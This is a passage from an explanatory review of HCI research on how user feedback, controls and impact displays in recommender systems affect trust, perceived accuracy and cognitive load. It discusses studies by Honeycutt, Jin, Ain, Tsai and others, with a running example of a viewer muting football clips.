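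The first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these possibilities. It combined some of the 2020 data with new participants, for a total of 107. Accuracy stayed at 80 percent. Some people fixed boxes and others only judged them, and within each group some believed the system was updating. This belief made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. People who fixed boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, but this difference was only just significant.

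The paper's abstract reports that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in this kind of task, but that was the 2020 result. In the 2026 experiment, the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance, and the difference in trust was not significant. This doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because an experiment of this size has only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in 2020.

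The other two experiments, with 144 people from Mechanical Turk and 94 students, used excerpts from textbooks. A classifier labelled each excerpt as history or computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to the label. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the labels and rated the words, and a third also chose a better list of words. Feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust or their estimates of accuracy in either experiment. Participants in every group thought the classifier improved over the three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at 80 percent. In the face experiment, accuracy had also stayed constant, but people had thought the system was getting worse.

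Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether feedback has a right answer. A box either surrounds a face or doesn't, so users who fix one are dealing with the system's mistake. Choosing the five words that best identify a history text is partly a matter of opinion, so users may feel more like they are teaching the system to think as they do.

The harm found with faces did not appear with texts, but the results don't establish that opinion made the difference. That explanation is reasonable, though the researchers never varied the role of opinion within one experiment. The text classifier also gave reasons for its labels, which the face detector did not. And the text labels had right answers, since every excerpt came from either a history or a computer science book.

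### A matter of taste with a right answer

If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, their warning applies less to recommenders than to systems that label images. Liking a carbonara video or asking for more gardening tells the app about a preference it could not have known for certain, rather than correcting a mistake. Feedback to recommenders is also usually optional, whereas all of their experiments required it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a study in which people who could adjust the settings of an academic paper recommender found the same recommendations more relevant.

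Some feedback to recommenders does correct facts. Instagram shows people the interests it has inferred and lets them reject the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues found that 41 percent of rejections concerned something the person had viewed without being interested in it, 29 percent a passing interest, and 21 percent something that had never interested them. Deleting "sports betting" because you have never cared about it is close to deleting a box from a tree. A viewer who has to do this every week may mainly learn how often the app is wrong about her.

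Repeated unwanted items are a less obvious case. A user who mutes football is expressing a taste, but whether football then disappears is a question of fact. Every football clip she sees after that is an error she can recognise immediately, and she has to act again to remove it. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, describe platforms' tools against unwanted content as often too weak and slow to adapt. Audits have found that the same kind of button can work well or hardly at all, depending on how people use it.

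Honeycutt and colleagues cite similar findings from studies of teams, in which members trusted a leader more for considering their input but lost trust when the leader ignored it. They also cite evidence that people whose feedback has no meaningful effect on a system can end up more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any. An impact display that repeatedly shows "no change" might have this effect, although nobody appears to have tested it in a recommender.

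### Losing trust for a good reason

Trust may fall because the recommender works poorly, even if the display is sound. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted when it results from the system's trustworthiness, and distrust warranted when it results from the system's inability to do what people rely on it to do. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by changing how well the system works and seeing whether trust changes with it.

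Suppose one version of the mute button removes nine football clips in ten, and another removes one in ten. If a panel showing the results lowers trust in the weak button but not in the strong one, the loss of trust is justified, because people have learned that the weak button does little. If the panel lowers trust in both equally, it is harming trust in a button that works, perhaps by drawing attention to the few clips that button misses.

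In the email experiments, explanations clearly lowered trust in the classifier that was wrong about a quarter of the time, but not in the one that was wrong about one time in eighteen, so the loss of trust looks largely justified. It looks unjustified in the 2020 face experiment, because people who corrected boxes lost trust after seeing exactly as many errors as everyone else, and the loss didn't depend on whether the system was improving.

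A loss of trust can also be partly justified and partly unjustified. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports experiments with an AI whose stated confidence was too high or too low. Helping participants spot the mismatch reduced average trust in the confidence scores from 4.92 to 4.18 when they were too high, and from 4.91 to 4.26 when they were too low. Both reductions were reasonable because the scores were wrong. But trust in the underconfident AI's overall capability also fell, from 4.93 to 4.28, even though such a system is right more often than its scores suggest.

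The carbonara viewer could make the same leap. If the panel shows six football clips after she has muted football, she has good reason to stop relying on the mute button but no new reason to doubt the app's recipes. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) similarly argues that an accurate explanation may give people reasons to distrust a system in some respects, and that this distrust can be the right response. Asking separately about trust in the button and in the recommendations would show whether distrust had spread further than the evidence supports.

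The display that people find clearest may not be the one that best guides their trust. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, participants rated how well they could see what their feedback had changed in an AI agent's behaviour. Ratings were highest among those who saw the old and new behaviour in the situation they had commented on (5.06, compared with 4.55 for examples chosen to highlight differences). But when participants decided whether to let the agent act for them, only those who had seen the chosen examples delegated to agents significantly better than the ones they declined to use. A company that picked its mute panel by asking which version raised trust most might make a worse mistake by discarding the accurate panel, with six football clips in it, and leaving the mute button as it was.

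## Which users benefit and what the display costs them

Even when a display shows a change the user wanted, reading it takes effort. Suppose the carbonara viewer mutes football, and six of her next twenty videos change. Studying the panel that shows this takes time she could spend watching videos. She may also have to remember the old list to make sense of the new one, and then decide whether to undo the mute, adjust something else or do nothing.

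Marking the six new videos saves her from having to remember the old list, but it barely reduces the other two burdens, and each visible change may prompt another decision. The few laboratory participants who disliked the news reader's previews also complained mainly about the effort.

*A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (2020) found a similar drawback in explanations, which mostly reduced efficiency because users had more information to process. Eye tracking, which records where people look, can measure how much attention an explanation takes. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026) used it to examine whether visual attention accounts for the effects of explanations on understanding and trust. Studies of impact displays have instead relied on clicks, hovers and participants' comments.

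### More controls, more effort, better songs

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's attention and memory. Jin, Cardoso and Verbert (2017), in *How Do Different Levels of User Control Affect Cognitive Load*, measured it in a music recommender with the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire that gives a score from 0 to 100. People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Eye tracking and brain recordings can follow cognitive load from moment to moment, but they are hard to set up in an online study.

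Ninety Spotify users from Mechanical Turk tried three versions of the recommender in varying order. The first only let them sort and rate the recommended songs. The second also let them choose which of their favourite artists, songs and genres the recommendations drew on, and the third added controls for how much each counted. After each version, participants rated 20 songs and filled in the effort questionnaire. The study used three algorithms, with 30 people each, and the table averages the results across them.

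| | Sorting | Sorting and choosing sources | Sorting, choosing and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort (0–100) | 32 | 44 | 53 |
| Score based on song ratings | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

With every algorithm, the version with all the controls took significantly more effort than sorting alone and produced significantly better-rated songs. The second step brought less improvement than the first for nearly as much extra effort. When all the controls were available, only 12 to 21 percent of participants' interactions involved the weighting controls. More than half involved sorting and rating, though that share may be inflated because everyone had to rate 20 songs.

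Jin and colleagues concluded that the weighting controls appeal mainly to people with experience of recommenders. Of the participants who wanted to use these controls, 91 percent had such experience. But 87 percent of all participants were familiar with recommenders, so the 91 percent figure is weak evidence of who benefits.

The study tested controls and impact displays together. When people added an artist, the list updated, and clicking on the artist highlighted the songs that artist had contributed. The extra effort could therefore have come from deciding what to add or from working out what the addition had done. A single score for the whole task can't separate these two sources, and it also combines concentration with hurry and frustration.

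### When two controls took less effort than one

Jin, Tintarev and Verbert (2018), in *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems*, tested three controls separately and in combination: sorting and removing songs, choosing the sources, and changing the weights. They randomly assigned 240 people to eight versions, 30 to each, with none, one, two or all three of the controls. Everyone spent at least ten minutes with the recommender before rating 20 songs.

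Choosing sources and changing weights each raised mental effort when offered alone. People who could do both reported less effort than people who could do only one, and having all three controls didn't significantly increase effort. In the 2017 study, by contrast, each added control tended to make the task more demanding. Participants in that study tried all three versions and could compare them, while each participant in 2018 saw only one.

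The design of the screen may also partly explain why more complex versions didn't take more effort. To keep the layout constant, the researchers left every control visible and greyed out those that didn't work. People with only the weighting sliders had to look past a whole panel they couldn't use, which could be confusing or frustrating, while people with everything switched on did not. The researchers later acknowledged that the greyed-out controls may have affected the result, so it is poor evidence that designers can add controls to a screen without increasing the effort of using it.

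Jin and colleagues concluded that letting people both choose sources and change weights gave the best balance between effort and acceptance, which they measured by how many of the songs people liked. They also concluded that people without any control accepted the fewest songs. Their statistical model doesn't seem to support the second conclusion, because in it either control on its own lowered acceptance. If the researchers coded the versions in the usual way, that means lower than with no control at all.

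### Musical expertise and visual memory

The same experiment tested the effects of two personal traits, musical sophistication and visual memory. Participants answered ten questions about their musical sophistication, meaning their ability to engage with music. They also took a visual memory test, in which they watched tiles light up and then selected them in the same order. Visual memory had no significant effect on effort or acceptance, although the researchers had expected people with better visual memory to find the interface less demanding.

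More musically sophisticated participants thought the recommendations were better and accepted more of them, but this doesn't mean that they gained more from the controls. If an expert accepts 12 songs without a control and 14 with it, while a novice accepts 8 and 10, the control helps them equally.

In *Effects of personal characteristics in control-oriented user interfaces for music recommender systems*, Jin, Tintarev and colleagues (2019) tested this distinction by reanalysing the 2018 data. They found that musical sophistication did not significantly change the effect of the controls on acceptance. They still suggest that sophisticated users make better use of the controls, but their test does not support this.

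The two papers also report conflicting results on whether expertise makes it easier to choose songs. The 2018 paper reports that musically sophisticated people found choosing harder, which lowered acceptance. The 2019 paper reports the opposite, although both analysed the same 240 people. The questionnaire mixed statements about how easy it was to choose with one about feeling overwhelmed, so a scoring error could have reversed the result, and neither version is a reliable basis for design.

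### Charts that update with the songs

The 2019 paper added two experiments with bubble charts, in which each circle stands for a recommended song. The simple chart only labelled the circles, while the complex chart coloured them by genre, sized them by popularity and positioned them by two musical features, such as how danceable and how cheerful the song was.

In the first experiment, with 96 people and no steering controls, the two charts didn't differ significantly in mental effort, acceptance or how varied the songs seemed. In the second, all 158 people had the full set of controls, and some had the simple chart while others had the complex one. This experiment came closest to testing an impact display because the chart updated after each change to the recommender's settings.

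Both charts made the songs seem more varied and better chosen than the controls alone did. But the complex chart also made it harder to choose songs, which made the system seem less useful and lowered acceptance. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and acceptance didn't differ significantly between the versions. Scores on a general mental effort questionnaire didn't differ significantly either, even though the complex chart made choosing harder.

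The complex chart increased perceived variety for people with high musical sophistication but made little difference for people with low sophistication (p < 0.05 for the difference). This is the only result in the three experiments where a personal trait changed what people gained from an interface. Jin and colleagues didn't measure perceived transparency or perceived control, and they studied trust only where it would lead people to accept songs.

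Visual memory again had no significant effect, even though the charts replaced old circles with new ones without marking the changes. But participants were putting together a playlist and didn't need to know what had changed, so this is weak evidence that remembering the old recommendations takes little effort. To find out what her mute removed, the carbonara viewer would have to compare the old recommendations with the new ones.

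The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing changes from the effect of having a chart. Separating them would require another group with the same controls and a static chart, or a comparison between charts that did and didn't mark new songs.

### Pictures or sentences

The format of a display could affect how much it burdens users, even when the information stays the same. Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual or Textual*, using explanations on the CourseMapper platform. Fifty-four people examined, in random order, visual and written explanations of the videos recommended for the concepts they had marked.

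The visual version gave each concept a colour. A coloured band beside each video showed how closely the video matched each concept, and users could open word clouds and bar charts for more detail. The written version gave the same information in sentences and percentages.

| Average rating | Text | Visual | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the explanations' level of detail (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | 0.378 |
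| Perceived transparency (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | 0.426 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | 0.007 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | 0.014 |

The visual version increased trust and satisfaction but didn't significantly affect the other two measures. The question about control was about how much detail people saw in the explanations, so it doesn't measure whether they felt able to influence the recommendations.

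Both versions linked the concepts a student had chosen to the resulting videos, but neither was an impact display, because neither showed how changing those concepts would affect the list. A student thinking of removing "loops" could see which videos matched it, but not which videos would replace them.

Ain and colleagues write that the visual version increased "appropriate trust", meaning that people relied on good recommendations and recognised bad ones. But the trust questionnaire measured only how willing people were to depend on the system. Ain and colleagues also say that the visual version led to faster decisions, but they base this on participants' comments, not on measured times.

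The visual version showed its coloured bands from the start, while the written version showed the corresponding percentages only after a click on "Show Similarity". Some participants preferred the visual version because they didn't have to click for information. Part of the gain in trust might therefore come from showing the information immediately rather than from the visual format.

### Which personalities preferred which format

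Ain and colleagues also tested whether ten personal traits changed the effect of the format. Three did:

- **Agreeableness:** The visual version increased perceived control over detail only for people who scored high on this trait.
- **Conscientiousness:** People with average or high scores trusted the visual version more and were more satisfied with it, while people with low scores showed no such difference.
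- **Intuitive decision-making:** People who relied least on intuition trusted the visual version 0.42 points more than the text. For the most intuitive people, the difference was only 0.07 points and not significant.

Familiarity with charts, technical expertise and enjoyment of demanding thinking made no significant difference.

These effects may be chance findings. Ain and colleagues tested ten traits against four outcomes, which makes 40 tests. About two would be significant at the 5 percent level even if no trait mattered, and they found four. They say their results remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but the published test statistics are too weak to be significant after a correction covering all 40 tests. With 54 people, the study could also have missed real differences. Ain and colleagues conclude that designers may not need to match the format to people's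 personalities.

Other differences between users may matter more. Jin and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which people's preferred way of interacting with a recommender depended on their knowledge of the subject, their tendency to trust and their persistence in making choices. In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) found that reactions to the level of detail in an explanation depended on both the type of user and the explanation's goal.

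### Adding explanations to controls

People can use the same recommender for very different purposes. Tsai (2019) points out in *Controllability and Explainability in a Hybrid Social Recommender System* that one person at a conference may want to meet researchers with similar interests while another needs someone to share a ride to the airport. Tsai's recommenders therefore combine several ways of matching people and let users change how much each one counts.

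The resulting changes can be confusing. Suppose Ana scores 0.9 for similar publications and 0.2 for shared interests, while Ben scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, Ben ranks higher, by 0.60 to 0.55. If the user raises the weight of publications to 70 percent, Ana moves ahead, by 0.69 to 0.56. The user may want to know why Ben fell, having given no negative feedback about him.

Explanations could help users, but they also give them more to read. In an experiment by Tsai and Brusilovsky with 33 people, explanations made an interactive recommender seem significantly more explainable but lowered perceived control. The explanations may have overloaded people or made them more aware of how much the system decides without them.

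In *The effects of controllability and explainability in a social recommender system*, Tsai and Brusilovsky (2020) tested user controls and explanations together in a controlled study with 50 people. Their system, Relevance Tuner+, lets users adjust the mix of sources and explains how both the mix and each source relate to the current ranking. An impact display would also compare that ranking with the previous one, showing, for example, that Ana had risen and Ben had fallen because of the new weights. That might make people feel more in control than an ordinary explanation does, but it would give them more to read.

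### When to show the change and how much to show

Designers can reduce these costs in several ways, but the evidence for them varies.

| Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Highlight changes instead of only refreshing the list | Tested: nine of eleven laboratory participants preferred highlighting |
| Keep charts simple | Partly tested: the complex music chart made choosing harder, but no study has tested this for impact displays alone |
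| Use visual cues instead of text | Tested for explanations: trust and satisfaction rose, but not perceived transparency |
| Show a short cue first and details on demand | Suggested by participants and researchers, but not tested separately |
| Offer a periodic summary instead of a full log | Suggested by participants only |

Many CourseMapper participants liked understanding the colours at a glance, and 36 of the 54 found the detailed explanations unnecessary. But some felt more in control with the written version because they could decide what to open. Ain and colleagues recommend simple explanations with further detail on demand. For the carbonara viewer, this could be a line reading "6 videos changed" that opens the full comparison when she taps it.

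A drawback of putting the display behind a tap is that users may never open it. Most people ignore recommender controls, and an unopened display takes little attention but can't improve anyone's understanding. An experiment could compare a panel that opens automatically, the same panel behind a tap, and no panel. It should measure how long people spend on the panel and whether they can predict what their next mute will do, because a panel that people ignore would score well on mental effort alone.

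The people who asked for a weekly or monthly summary instead of the full Data Diary were reacting to a mock-up and never had to use either one to solve a problem. A summary might be enough to show someone whether football has become less common in their feed, but to find out why it came back, they would need the individual entries, including those for the four clips they watched to the end. An app could open with the summary and let people open the entries from there, but researchers would need to test whether people can find the cause that way.
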